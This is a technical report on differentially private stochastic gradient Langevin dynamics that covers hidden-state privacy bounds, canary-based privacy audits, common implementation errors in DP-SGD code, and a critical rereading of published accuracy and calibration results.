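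All three results can accommodate per-example clipping. Asoodeh and Diaz, and also Chien and Li, include it in their algorithms. Bertazzi and colleagues assume bounded gradients and add a penalty whose gradient need not be bounded, which matches DP-SGLD with an unclipped Gaussian prior. By our reading, their proof also works when clipping supplies the bound. The difficulty is the size of the resulting privacy bounds.

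For Chien and Li's bound, suppose the gradient is smooth with largest curvature L. Each step can then widen a gap by a factor of 1 + ηL, so noise from much earlier steps hardly helps to hide it. Only about the last 1/(2ηL) steps count. With full batches and noise variance 2Tη/n per step, hiding a gap of D takes

μ² ≥ D² · 2ηL · n/(2Tη) = nLD²/T.

In the example with L = 1, this is μ ≥ 346D. To reach μ = 0.2, the weight vector would have to stay within a region 0.0006 across, which is smaller than the noise one step adds to one weight. Before the privacy loss levels off, the bound is no better than ordinary composition. With full batches, composition would need about 3 × 10⁹ × D² steps to reach that level.

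Asoodeh and Diaz use the fact that noise makes different weight vectors harder to tell apart. For weights at opposite ends of the domain, this works only if the noise from one step makes their distributions overlap. With a domain of diameter D = 1 and noise of 0.00316 in the relevant direction, we calculated an overlap of about 10^(−5,400), which is too small to give a usable reduction in the privacy loss on its own. Random batches can help, and Chien and Li note that the bound depends heavily on them. With full batches, the bound is no better than the one from adding noise once to weights that may differ by D.

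Bertazzi and colleagues avoid the bounded domain. Let m and L now be the smallest and largest curvature of the penalty. In this report's notation, their guarantee for the final weights is

ε = A/4 + √(A log(1/δ)), with A = (nC²/T) · (2(L + 1)/(m − ηL²/2) + 1)².

The bound doesn't include the number of steps, so it holds for runs of any length. But the expression in the second pair of brackets is always greater than 3, so in the example A is more than 9 × 120,000 and ε is more than 270,000 for every penalty. With the Gaussian prior of standard deviation 0.1, ε is about 4 × 10¹⁰.

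The bound is this large because the proof allows one record to send the two runs into different valleys. The distance between the runs then depends on the clipping norm and the penalty but not on the number of records. Bertazzi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't improve with dataset size, and they list the effect of dataset and batch size as an open problem. Their guarantee does improve when each record's gradient is the same at all weights, as in our quadratic example, but a deep network's gradients vary with the weights.

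### What a practitioner may claim

For a deep network trained with DP-SGLD, the ε to report comes from a step-by-step accountant. In the running example with Poisson batches and add/remove adjacency, this is the Rényi bound of ε = 0.90 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who sees only the final weights may learn less, but the user can't quantify the difference.

Hidden-state bounds also suit DP-SGLD poorly because they cover a single final weight vector, while DP-SGLD users normally want several posterior samples. The bounds assume that the attacker has no information about the intermediate weights. Publishing the last 100 vectors, a saved checkpoint or a training curve computed from the private records breaks this assumption, as does letting participants see the weights during training.

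A smaller ε is defensible for a strongly convex model, such as the logistic regression on fixed features, if the user keeps every intermediate weight vector secret and checks that the theorem covers the learning rate, clipping, adjacency and batching method. The step-by-step ε is also worth calculating, because it is sometimes smaller in a short run.

Evidence that a chain has converged doesn't justify a lower ε, though it may support the chain's uncertainty estimates. Someone who trains a deep network with unclipped SGLD and has no proven bound on its gradients currently has no ε to report, even if the chain appears to have converged.

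## Testing the guarantee and finding implementation errors

The ε computed by a privacy accountant is valid only if the training code matches the accountant's assumptions. Code that adds too little noise usually trains a more accurate model, so users are unlikely to notice the error from accuracy. An audit tests the program by attacking the models it produces. A successful attack gives a lower bound on ε, and if that exceeds the accountant's upper bound, there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

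### How an audit bounds ε

The auditor takes a dataset D and adds one unusual record, a canary, to get D′. They train many models on each dataset and give every model a score, such as its loss on the canary. If the score passes a threshold, they guess that the model was trained on D′. FP is the probability of guessing D′ for a model trained on D, and FN is the probability of guessing D for a model trained on D′.

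Differential privacy limits both error rates, because its definition covers every set of outcomes, including the set of weights that lead the auditor to guess D′. This set has probability 1 − FN under D′ and FP under D, so 1 − FN ≤ e^ε · FP + δ. The same argument for the opposite guess gives 1 − FP ≤ e^ε · FN + δ. Solving for ε,

ε ≥ log((1 − δ − FN)/FP) and ε ≥ log((1 − δ − FP)/FN).

The auditor reports the larger bound. A finite number of models gives only estimates of FP and FN, so the auditor replaces both with upper confidence limits. These are usually Clopper–Pearson limits, which come from the exact binomial distribution.

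Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a public implementation of a private training method with a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵ on MNIST. Their canary was a mislabelled test image with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it. The loss on the canary fell below a chosen threshold for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it.

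These counts give FP = 0.00174 and 1 − FN = 0.04922. The first formula gives log(0.04921/0.00174) = 3.34, and the second gives only 0.05. The attack misses the canary 95% of the time, but its guesses of D′ are nearly always right, which is enough to give a large lower bound on ε. With extremely cautious confidence limits of 0.00274 for FP and 0.04491 for 1 − FN, the bound is log(0.04490/0.00274) ≈ 2.80, more than ten times the claimed ε.

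Tramèr and colleagues note that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. We checked this for 500 models per dataset at about the same error rates, which means 1 false positive and 25 correct detections. The upper limit on the false positive rate is then 0.0148 and the lower limit on the correct detection rate is 0.0283, which gives a lower bound on ε of about 0.65.

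A different conversion can give a higher lower bound on ε from the same counts. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) first computes the bound μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FP) − Φ⁻¹(FN) and then converts it to a bound on ε. With the cautious limits above, μ ≥ 2.78 − 1.70 = 1.08 and ε ≥ 4.8. This conversion assumes that the trade-off between the two error rates has the Gaussian shape, which is only approximately true for DP-SGD.

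The confidence level also depends on how the auditor chooses the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs using 2,000 extra models, which they then discarded. Many audits instead try every threshold on the same scores and report the best bound. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated this shortcut on a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ of 2. With 10,000 scores per dataset, bounds with a nominal confidence of 95% were too high in 19.4% of audits, so an auditor who takes this shortcut could report a violation in correct code.

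### Why a low result proves nothing

A low bound may mean that the program is private, but it may also mean that the attack was weak, a different canary would have worked, or the auditor trained too few models. Differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, but an audit tests only one or a few.

The number of models limits the ε that an audit can show, even with a perfect attack. If the auditor makes no mistakes on N models trained on each dataset, the 95% upper limit on each error rate is still 1 − 0.05^{1/N}. For N = 100 this is 0.030, so the audit cannot show an ε above 3.5, even if the true ε is much larger.

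Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious records during training. The filter leaves the proven ε unchanged, but existing attacks with planted images then often measure an ε near zero. Either the filtered algorithm is more private than the proof shows, or the attacks are too weak to detect the leak. Modi and colleagues warn that the audited value is not a formal guarantee.

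### The attack on SGLD networks

Heller and Fetaya attacked unclipped SGLD on LeNet5, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST with a batch size of 4. To make the canary, they trained several models and picked an image on which all of them agreed. They altered it with DeepFool, a method for finding small changes that flip a classifier's decision, until every model misclassified it. They then replaced the original image in the dataset with the altered one, keeping the original label. A model can classify the altered image correctly only if it has learned that specific image, so its presence in the training data is easy to detect.

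They trained 500 models, each on one of the two datasets, chosen at random. They then fitted a linear classifier to guess which dataset a model was trained on, using four features based on the probabilities the model assigned to labels for the original and altered images. They measured the classifier's error rates on another 500 models. They repeated this for each epoch, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and 90% confidence.

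The attack succeeded, and Heller and Fetaya conclude that SGLD can produce non-private models. They note that even a moderate lower bound on ε is serious, because at ε = 3 an attacker can identify the dataset with about 95% accuracy. Using separate models for evaluation avoids the threshold problem. However, the 90% confidence level applies to each epoch separately, so confidence in the highest point on the curve is below 90%.

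Heller and Fetaya report that their test could show an ε of at most 4.89. We calculate that the maximum is 4.42 with 250 models per dataset and no errors, and that reaching 4.89 would require 400 models per dataset. The discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion.

They then repeated the attack with per-example clipping at C = 0.2, using 200 models to fit the classifier and 200 to evaluate it. The attack found no privacy breach. The highest accuracy was 90.6%, about 8 percentage points below that of unclipped SGLD.

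The settings explain both results. Heller and Fetaya multiply the summed batch gradient by 0.001 and, by our calculation, add noise with standard deviation 0.000365 to each weight. Without clipping, a canary whose gradient has length 10 moves the weights by 0.01, or 27 standard deviations, in one step. Clipping at C = 0.2 limits this to 0.0002, or 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to σ = 1.83. The canary is also in the batch in only about one step in 15,000.

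We put these values into the Rényi formula for ten epochs with Poisson batches. With q = 4/60,000, K = 150,000 and order 63, K·log A is 0.456 and the bound is ε = 0.11 under add/remove adjacency. The attack replaces a record, so the relevant bound is about 0.22. Even the best possible attack would guess correctly only about 55% of the time, and 200 models are too few to distinguish that reliably from random guessing. The failed attack is therefore consistent with the guarantee, but it would also have missed a moderate error in the code.

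### Membership privacy

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Membership Privacy in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about unclipped SGLD, but they measured a weaker kind of privacy. They consider an attacker who already knows that a fraction λ of some candidate records were in the training data. After seeing the model, the attacker assigns probability P to a particular record having been there. They define the membership privacy loss as max(P − λ, 0), the amount by which seeing the model raises the attacker's estimate.

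They show that this membership privacy loss is at most a quarter of the gap between the actual model's loss on the record and a threshold based on the losses that models from the attacker's reference posterior have on it. For example, if λ = 0.5 and the actual loss is 0.2 below the threshold, P is at most 0.55. For SGLD after its initial phase, they bound the expected membership privacy loss by the same constant for every record.

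An algorithm can have a small expected privacy loss and still leak a person's data in rare runs. For example, if an algorithm prints a certain person's record in one run out of a hundred, the expected membership privacy loss for that person at λ = 0.5 is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, but the algorithm violates differential privacy for every δ below 0.01. The theorem also assumes a bounded loss, which ordinary deep networks don't have.

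In attacks on real datasets, Wu and colleagues found that SGLD leaked significantly less membership information than SGD and its variants. This is compatible with Heller and Fetaya's result, because Langevin noise can make typical records harder to detect and still fail to hide a canary, a record designed to stand out. The record of someone with an unusual medical history resembles the canary more than it resembles a typical record, so we would not use membership privacy as a substitute for an ε.

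### Audits that see only the final weights

Attacks on the final weights are the natural test for a user who publishes a single model. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* strengthens these attacks by replacing the canary image with a canary gradient. The auditor picks one weight and adds a gradient of length C that is nonzero only at that weight. The score is the change in that weight between the start and end of training. In a large network, the real gradients are spread over so many weights that they barely affect the chosen one.

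When the canary gradient entered all 250 steps, the audited ε matched the accountant's value on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In a network with only 68 weights, choosing a weight at random worked less well, so the auditors had to simulate the training first and pick the weight that moved least. When the gradient entered only every fifth or every twenty-fifth step, there was a gap between the audited and proven values. We expect an even larger gap in our running example, where a record enters about one step in 234.

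Dorseuil and colleagues re-ran this audit and one by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, which used a worst-case starting point for the weights, on a housing dataset. Both audits had chosen the threshold on the same scores. The table compares the average bounds from the original method with the best valid ones.

| Audit | Proven ε | Original method | Valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
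| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Canary gradient, housing data | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The valid methods are conservative, which explains part of the reduction. At large ε, the bounds are still close to the proven values, so the accountant does not badly overestimate ε in these settings. But the evidence that the accounting is tight is much weaker at ε = 1, which is in the range that DP-SGLD users choose when they want strong privacy.

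Some audits need less computation. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), the auditor includes or omits each of many canaries by a coin flip, trains the model once, guesses which canaries were included and counts the correct guesses. Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced this with 5,000 canaries at a proven ε of 8. The original method gave an average bound on ε of 3.57, and the best valid one was 13% lower. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) examines the gradients during training and can detect a violation before a single run has finished. Such a test suits DP-SGLD well because it directly measures the noise of individual steps.

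### Errors to look for

Audits of final weights are not sensitive enough to find every error. In the table above, they certified less than half of the proven value at ε = 1. Many errors are easier to find by inspecting one training step. The next table applies five common errors to the running example, with C = 1, η = 0.6, T = 1/2 and 15 epochs.

| Error | Consequence | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
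| Noise divided by B once too often | σ is 0.0053 instead of 1.35 | With all gradients and the prior term set to zero, one step moves the weights by 0.000012 instead of 0.00316 |
| σ not updated when η falls to 0.15 halfway, and the accountant uses the final σ throughout | Reported ε is 0.33 instead of 0.60 | Logged values of sB/(ηC), where s is the noise on the weights, differ from the accountant's σ |
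| Clipping the batch mean | One person can move the batch sum by 512 instead of 1 | Removing one record from a batch changes the sum by more than C |
| Shuffling with Poisson accounting | The proven ε is 16 instead of 0.79 | Full batches always contain exactly 256 examples |
| Add/remove accounting for a replacement claim | Reported ε is 0.79 where the bound is 1.7 | Swapping one record can move the sum by 2C |

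Tramèr and colleagues found the first error. Standard software averages the loss over the batch, so each example's gradient arrives already divided by the batch size B. The audited code clipped these smaller gradients to the full threshold C and then divided the sensitivity by B as well. With a batch size of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other private training code. They suggest checking that the batch gradient is never longer than B times its claimed sensitivity. By our reasoning, this check doesn't catch code that clips the batch mean, because the clipped mean has length at most C, which is B times the claimed sensitivity of C/B.

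Following a printed formula can also lead to too much noise. The survey by Bao and Bindschaedler gives two formulas for DP-SGD. Read literally, the first adds separate noise to each example's gradient before averaging, and the second adds the full noise after averaging. With a batch size of 256, the first gives 16 times the standard noise and the second gives 256 times. Code that follows either formula is more private than the accountant calculates, and the only symptom is poor accuracy.

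Each step must also draw new noise. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* cites a fix to a private training example for the numerical computing library JAX. The example had reused a random key, which can make noise that should be independent identical across steps. An attacker who sees several weight vectors can then subtract the noise. A user can test for this by running two steps with zero gradients and correlating the changes in the weights. With 100,000 weights, the correlation should be within about 0.01 of zero.

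Audits can also detect code that shuffles the data but computes its privacy guarantee as if it used Poisson sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* reports cases where the leakage measured with a worst-case attacker exceeds the Poisson guarantee. Logging the batch sizes takes one line of code and reveals most instances of this error, because batch sizes vary under Poisson sampling and stay constant under shuffling. However, a library that draws random batches of fixed size also produces constant sizes.

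*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates the comparison of neighbouring datasets. The tool runs a program on D and records each input to a noise function and each noisy output. It then runs the program on D′ with the same random numbers and makes the noise functions return the recorded outputs. Everything outside the noise functions should then be identical in both runs, and the inputs to those functions should differ by no more than the declared sensitivity. In the earlier batch-clipping example, the tool would find a difference of 1.3, which is above the declared limit of 0.5.

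Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. In Opacus, the training setup calculates the expected batch size from the number of records in the private dataset, which is itself private under add/remove adjacency. They consider this a violation for small datasets and note that someone had reported a similar issue more than two years earlier.

The same mistake is worse in DP-SGLD, because n also determines the noise level. Adding one person to 60,000 changes the noise's standard deviation by only one part in 120,000, but an attacker who sees every weight vector and can subtract the gradients has a noise sample for each weight at each step. With 100,000 weights and 3,516 steps, we calculate that the change in noise alone gives μ = √(2 × 100,000 × 3,516)/120,000 ≈ 0.22. This is as large as the privacy loss from the gradients, and it grows with the size of the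 network. Announcing n in advance, as recommended earlier, avoids this.

Cebere and colleagues found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, but they stress that passing their test doesn't prove code correct, because the test covers only the datasets and execution paths the user tries. We would run the one-step checks after every change to the training code and reserve a full audit for the final version.

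## Accuracy and calibration in the published experiments

Abadi and colleagues published the first accuracy figures for DP-SGD on MNIST in 2016. Their network classified 90% of the test digits correctly at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, all at δ = 10⁻⁵. They reduced each image to 60 numbers and used one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

A year later, a preprint by Li and colleagues reported far better results for DP-SGLD, using small convolutional networks on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of about 600,000 colour images of house numbers.

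| Method | ε, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | ε, SVHN | Accuracy, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private training | – | 99.23% | – | 92.80% |
| PATE, smaller ε | 2.04 | 98.00% | 5.04 | 82.76% |
| PATE, larger ε | 8.03 | 98.10% | 8.19 | 90.66% |
| DP-SGLD | 0.10 | 99.12% | 0.12 | 92.14% |
| DP-SGHMC | 0.24 | 99.28% | 0.43 | 92.84% |

PATE trains many "teacher" networks on private data and uses their noisy votes to label public images for a "student" network. SGHMC is related to SGLD but uses momentum. Li and colleagues write that they also compare their methods with DP-SGD, but their table has no row for it. A nearly perfect digit classifier at ε = 0.10 would be remarkable even today, so the privacy figure is worth checking.

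### Checking the MNIST result

As calculated earlier, the MNIST run reaches ε = 0.10 in fewer than 90 steps, about a third of an epoch. The preprint doesn't give the number of steps. The small-step rule is more generous at this noise level, but not by much. With C = 4 and T = 1/2, it gives μ² = 16Ση/n. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 0.10 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.0325, so the learning rates may sum to

60,000 × 0.0325²/16 ≈ 3.96.

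With a learning rate of 0.1k^(−1/3) at step k, the sum over the first K steps is about 0.15K^(2/3). It reaches 3.96 after about 140 steps, or a little more than half an epoch.

The preprint's own theorem gives a similar answer. Its example allows an initial learning rate of 0.103 at ε = 0.1, with 50,000 records, 10,000 steps and C = 1. If the constant stays the same, this limit is proportional to n/(C²K^(2/3)), where n is the number of records and K the number of steps. With C = 4 and 60,000 records, an initial rate of 0.1 is then allowed for at most about 215 steps, which is still less than one epoch. We wouldn't expect any method to reach 99% on MNIST that quickly at these learning rates, let alone collect posterior samples after burn-in.

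The Gaussian formula gives an ε of about 0.30 for ten epochs, compared with the earlier figure of 0.94 for 60,000 steps. The accountant may have received C = 1 while the training code used C = 4. This is only a guess, but it would reconcile the reported ε with a trained network. With C = 1, the small-step rule allows about 8,700 steps at ε = 0.10, or 35 epochs, which is a normal length for a training run.

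The SVHN result passes the same test. There C is 1, and ε = 0.12 at δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to μ ≈ 0.0327, so the learning rates can sum to at most 600,000 × 0.0327² ≈ 640. The preprint gives the learning rate as 0.1t^(1/3), which would grow during training, so we assume that the exponent should be −1/3. The limit then allows about 280,000 steps, or 360 epochs. The privacy accounting therefore gives no reason to doubt the SVHN figure, though it can't confirm the accuracy.

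For MNIST, we would not cite ε = 0.10. An accuracy of 99.12% would be outstanding even at an ε between 0.3 and 0.9, and a later experiment with the same update rule reached only 95% at ε ≈ 0.9. We checked only the 2017 preprint. Li and colleagues still claim state-of-the-art privacy and utility in the abstract of the 2019 version, so anyone who cites that version should repeat the calculation with its settings and step count.

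The results for Bayesian logistic regression are easier to believe. On the Adult census data at δ = 10⁻⁴, averaged over ten repetitions, DP-SGLD was more accurate than PATE and the hybrid sampler of Wang and colleagues. When ε was about 0.3 or higher, DP-SGLD needed no extra noise and matched non-private SGLD. PATE was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had no public unlabelled data.

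### DP-SGLD against DP-SGD

*Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability* gives the most detailed comparison, testing three Bayesian methods (DP-SGLD, Bayes by Backprop and MC Dropout) and ordinary DP-SGD on MNIST. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. MC Dropout switches off a random half of the units in each pass, during both training and prediction. All private runs lasted 15 epochs at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Gaussian formula gave an ε of 0.861 for DP-SGLD and 0.834 for the other methods.

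| Method | Dense network, private | Dense, non-private | Convolutional, private | Convolutional, non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD, Gaussian prior | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| SGLD, Laplacian prior | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 0.80 | 0.97 | – | – |
| MC Dropout | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| SGD | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

DP-SGLD beats DP-SGD by 13 percentage points on the dense network but ties with it on the convolutional network. Since every DP-SGLD run is also a DP-SGD run, Langevin sampling can't by itself explain the gap. The noise multipliers were nearly the same, at 1.27 for DP-SGLD by our calculation and 1.3 for the other methods. A DP-SGD run with the same learning rate, weight decay and prediction rule as the DP-SGLD run would have been almost identical to it, and we expect it would also have scored about 0.90.

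The learning rates are one likely cause. Zhang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ on the summed gradient for DP-SGLD, which is equivalent to 0.3 on the averaged gradient. They list 0.25 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.0002 for MC Dropout, but no value for DP-SGD. If the MC Dropout figure refers to plain gradient steps on the averaged gradient, it is 1/1,500 of the DP-SGLD rate. The whole MC Dropout run could then move the weight vector by at most 3,516 × 0.0002 × 1.5 ≈ 1.05, and the accuracy of 0.78 might result more from too little training than from too much privacy noise.

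The runs also appear to differ in their priors. The dense network has two hidden layers of 1,200 units and, by our count, about 2.4 million weights. The data barely constrain most of these weights, so noise accumulates in them. Each step adds noise with variance 5 × 10⁻⁶ to each weight. Without a prior, the variance added over 3,516 steps is 0.0176, a standard deviation of 0.13. The Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.1 multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.0005 per step, which holds the standard deviation of the accumulated noise at about 0.07. Zhang and colleagues list no prior for the DP-SGD run in the table, so its weights may have been noisier for this reason alone. Ordinary weight decay would give DP-SGD the same benefit.

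Averaging the predictions of several weight vectors might also have helped DP-SGLD. DP-SGD can do this too, at no cost in privacy.

Zhang and colleagues write that DP-SGLD loses little compared with its non-private version. It lost one point of accuracy on the convolutional network but five on the dense one. The comparison also favors DP-SGLD, because non-private SGLD already includes the Langevin noise, so the two methods differ only in clipping. DP-SGLD was less accurate than non-private SGD by seven points on the dense network and four on the convolutional one.

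Ryffel and colleagues also report higher accuracy than DP-SGD for logistic regression on several datasets. Their privacy proof assumes that the intermediate weights stay hidden (the hidden-state assumption), which allows less noise for the same ε. The DP-SGD guarantee holds even if every weight vector is released, so the accuracies they compare were obtained under different privacy guarantees.

### Calibration: the prior or the sampler?

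A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. We can estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting the test predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin.

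Zhang and colleagues trained each method with and without a Gaussian prior, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the prior from that of the sampler. These are the ECE values for the private networks:

| Network | Method | No prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | DP-SGD | 0.106 | 0.013 |
| Dense | DP-SGLD | 0.126 | 0.007 |
| Convolutional | DP-SGD | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| Convolutional | DP-SGLD | 0.043 | 0.003 |

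Adding the prior lowers the ECE by 0.093 to 0.119 on the dense network and by 0.032 to 0.040 on the convolutional one. Switching from DP-SGD to DP-SGLD has a much smaller effect. With the prior, it lowers the ECE by 0.006 on the dense network and 0.002 on the convolutional one. Without the prior, it raises the ECE by 0.020 and 0.006, respectively. DP-SGD with weight decay therefore achieves nearly all of the improvement.

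The remaining differences between the two samplers may be due to chance. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 0.95, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.002. The table also reports only one value for each setting, with no measure of variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ECE values on MNIST are small and that the effects of privacy and Bayesian methods on them are unclear.

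The MCE is even less informative here. For the private convolutional network with a Gaussian prior, DP-SGLD had an MCE of 0.775 but an ECE of only 0.003. A bin with a gap of 0.775 can therefore contain at most 0.003/0.775 ≈ 0.4% of the predictions, or about 39 test images, so a handful of unusual digits could produce the high MCE.

The prior worsened calibration in some experiments. It raised the ECE of private Bayes by Backprop from 0.167 to 0.204. In non-private training on the dense network, it raised the ECE of SGLD from 0.008 to 0.035 and that of SGD from 0.005 to 0.016. Weight decay seems to matter for calibration mainly when there is a lot of privacy noise to suppress.

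### A calibration gain from a single model

Knolle and colleagues set out to show that DP-SGD produces overconfident networks and that Langevin noise corrects this. They tested a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They also classified children's chest radiographs as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia, at ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁴. For the radiographs, they froze a network trained on public photographs and trained two dense layers on top.

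| Data | Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD, not private | 0.984 | 0.0020 |
| MNIST | DP-SGD | 0.967 | 0.0210 |
| MNIST | DP-SGLD | 0.963 | 0.0044 |
| Radiographs | SGD, not private | 0.857 | 0.0526 |
| Radiographs | DP-SGD | 0.783 | 0.1790 |
| Radiographs | DP-SGLD | 0.786 | 0.0833 |

DP-SGLD had nearly the same accuracy as DP-SGD, but its ECE was just over a fifth as large on MNIST and about half as large on the radiographs. If all the calibration error on the radiographs is overconfidence, the DP-SGD model was on average 96% confident and right 78% of the time, while the DP-SGLD model was 87% confident and right 79% of the time. A doctor who relied on the stated confidence would be misled less often with the DP-SGLD model, though that model would still be overconfident.

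The cause of the improvement is less clear. Knolle and colleagues evaluate one final set of weights and acknowledge that their method gives only a point estimate. The improvement therefore can't have come from averaging over posterior samples, which is the usual reason to expect better calibration from a Bayesian network. Their printed algorithm also doesn't keep the temperature constant, because as the learning rate decays, its noise shrinks faster than the Langevin equation requires.

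Besides using the new noise rule, the algorithm adds noise to each gradient before clipping and uses a decaying learning rate. Either change could affect confidence, and Knolle and colleagues leave the effect of both on calibration to future work. Running DP-SGD with the same pre-clipping noise, learning rates and weight decay would isolate the effect of the noise rule. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay alone reduced the ECE of DP-SGD on a convolutional network from 0.037 to 0.005, a larger reduction than Knolle and colleagues report on MNIST. This is only a rough comparison because the networks and privacy levels differ.

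A recalibrated DP-SGD model would be another useful baseline. Recalibration uses held-out data to adjust a trained network's confidence scores. Knolle and colleagues note that it can improve calibration considerably without loss of accuracy, but relies on the held-out data resembling the data the model is later used on. In private training, the held-out data must also be public, or recalibration must use part of the privacy budget.

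### The regression test

Classification accuracy reveals little about posterior uncertainty, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a regression for which they knew how the data arose. They drew 400 points from a random smooth curve, with noise of standard deviation |0.3x + 0.6| at input x, and used 250 for training and 150 for testing. The networks had two hidden layers of 200 units. Private training took 200 full-batch epochs with ε = 4.21 and δ = 1/250. The table gives the median squared error over 20 simulations:

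| Method | Private | Non-private |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 0.510 | 0.523 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1.276 | 0.562 |
| MC Dropout | 0.682 | 0.591 |

DP-SGLD had the lowest error, and privacy barely changed its uncertainty bands. MC Dropout's bands became so wide outside the training range that they provided little information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DP-SGLD is the most desirable of the three for private uncertainty estimates.

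The settings weaken that conclusion. The listed settings for DP-SGLD are C = 100 and a learning rate of 0.00025, but we had to work out whether that rate applies to the summed or the averaged gradient. If it applies to the summed gradient, as in the MNIST experiment, then σ = 1/(100 × √0.00025) = 0.63 and ε is about 300. If it applies to the averaged gradient, then σ = 1/(100 × √(0.00025/250)) = 10, which matches the noise multiplier of the other two methods and reproduces ε = 4.21. We therefore think the rate applies to the averaged gradient.

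On that reading, the learning rates over 200 steps sum to only 0.05, so the run lasts a full relaxation time only in directions with a curvature of at least 20. The noise accumulated in each weight has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.00025/250) ≈ 0.014, compared with 0.1 for the Gaussian prior in the MNIST experiment. Where the data only weakly constrain the weights, the samples would hardly have moved from their starting values. Privacy may have left the uncertainty bands unchanged because the chain was too short to reach the posterior with or without clipping.

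All three methods used σ = 10, but their learning rates and clipping norms differed, so the weight noise per step (ησC/B) was 0.001 for DP-SGLD, 0.004 for MC Dropout and 0.04 for Bayes by Backprop. Error also rose with the noise across the three methods, so tuning could again account for much of the difference in error.

Zhang and colleagues say they recorded the weights from 1,000 iterations for this experiment, but 200 epochs of full-batch training contain only 200 steps. If the run continued to 1,000 steps at the same noise, μ would be √1,000/10 ≈ 3.16 and ε about 12.7.

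### Risk bounds and recent experiments

Ge and colleagues offer the strongest theoretical result on the accuracy of SGLD networks. They bound the excess risk, the amount by which a trained network's expected loss on new data exceeds that of the best possible function. Apart from constants and a small term for the confidence level, the bound is

approximation error + optimisation error + KL/n.

The approximation error is the excess risk of the best network of the chosen size. The optimisation error is the gap between the trained network's training loss and the lowest achievable training loss. The KL divergence measures how far the data have moved the distribution of the final weights from that of a reference process with the same noise but no gradients.

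Noise can help by reducing this last term. At step k, the gradient g_k shifts the weights by η_k g_k, while the noise has variance 2η_k/γ. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so the step contributes η_k²‖g_k‖²/(4η_k/γ) = γη_k‖g_k‖²/4. More noise means a smaller γ and a smaller contribution, because the weights then carry less information about the particular training set.

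Ge and colleagues show that, for a target function with smoothness β on d input variables, the excess risk falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. No method can achieve a faster rate in general. With β = 2 and d = 6, the rate is n^(−0.4), so ten times as much data reduces the excess risk by a factor of about 2.5. The same rate holds for clipped SGLD under matching conditions, and the PAC-Bayesian argument for it does not assume that clipped gradients are unbiased.

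The theorem assumes that optimisation succeeds. With p weights, the optimisation error must be at most of order p/n, and Ge and colleagues state that controlling this error is beyond the scope of the paper. For a non-convex network with added noise, this is the hardest part of the problem. The theorem also requires γ times a sum of squared gradient sizes to stay nearly constant as n grows. Ge and colleagues don't show that the settings needed for privacy satisfy either condition.

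By our rough calculation for unclipped SGLD with small steps, these two conditions conflict. Near a quadratic minimum, Langevin noise keeps the training loss about D/(2γ) above its lowest value, where D is the number of directions the data determine. Reducing this excess to order p/n requires γ to be at least of order Dn/p. But the descent from the initial loss to the minimum alone makes the quantity in the other condition at least of order γ/p, so γ can be at most of order p, apart from logarithms. Both conditions can hold only if D is at most of order p²/n, and in the theorem p²/n is much smaller than p. Ge and colleagues suggest that weight decay could help by discounting early gradients. This might ease the conflict, but they only sketch the idea.

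Their simulations compared a non-convex penalty with a convex one in the sparse linear regression mentioned earlier. Under the non-convex penalty, training without noise got stuck, with the length of the relevant coefficients near 6 when the true value was 10. Moderate noise prevented this and lowered the test error. Under the convex penalty, training could not get stuck in this way, and every positive noise level increased the error. In deep quantile regressions, averaged over 100 repetitions, small amounts of noise made little difference, and the largest amount increased the error in all six settings.

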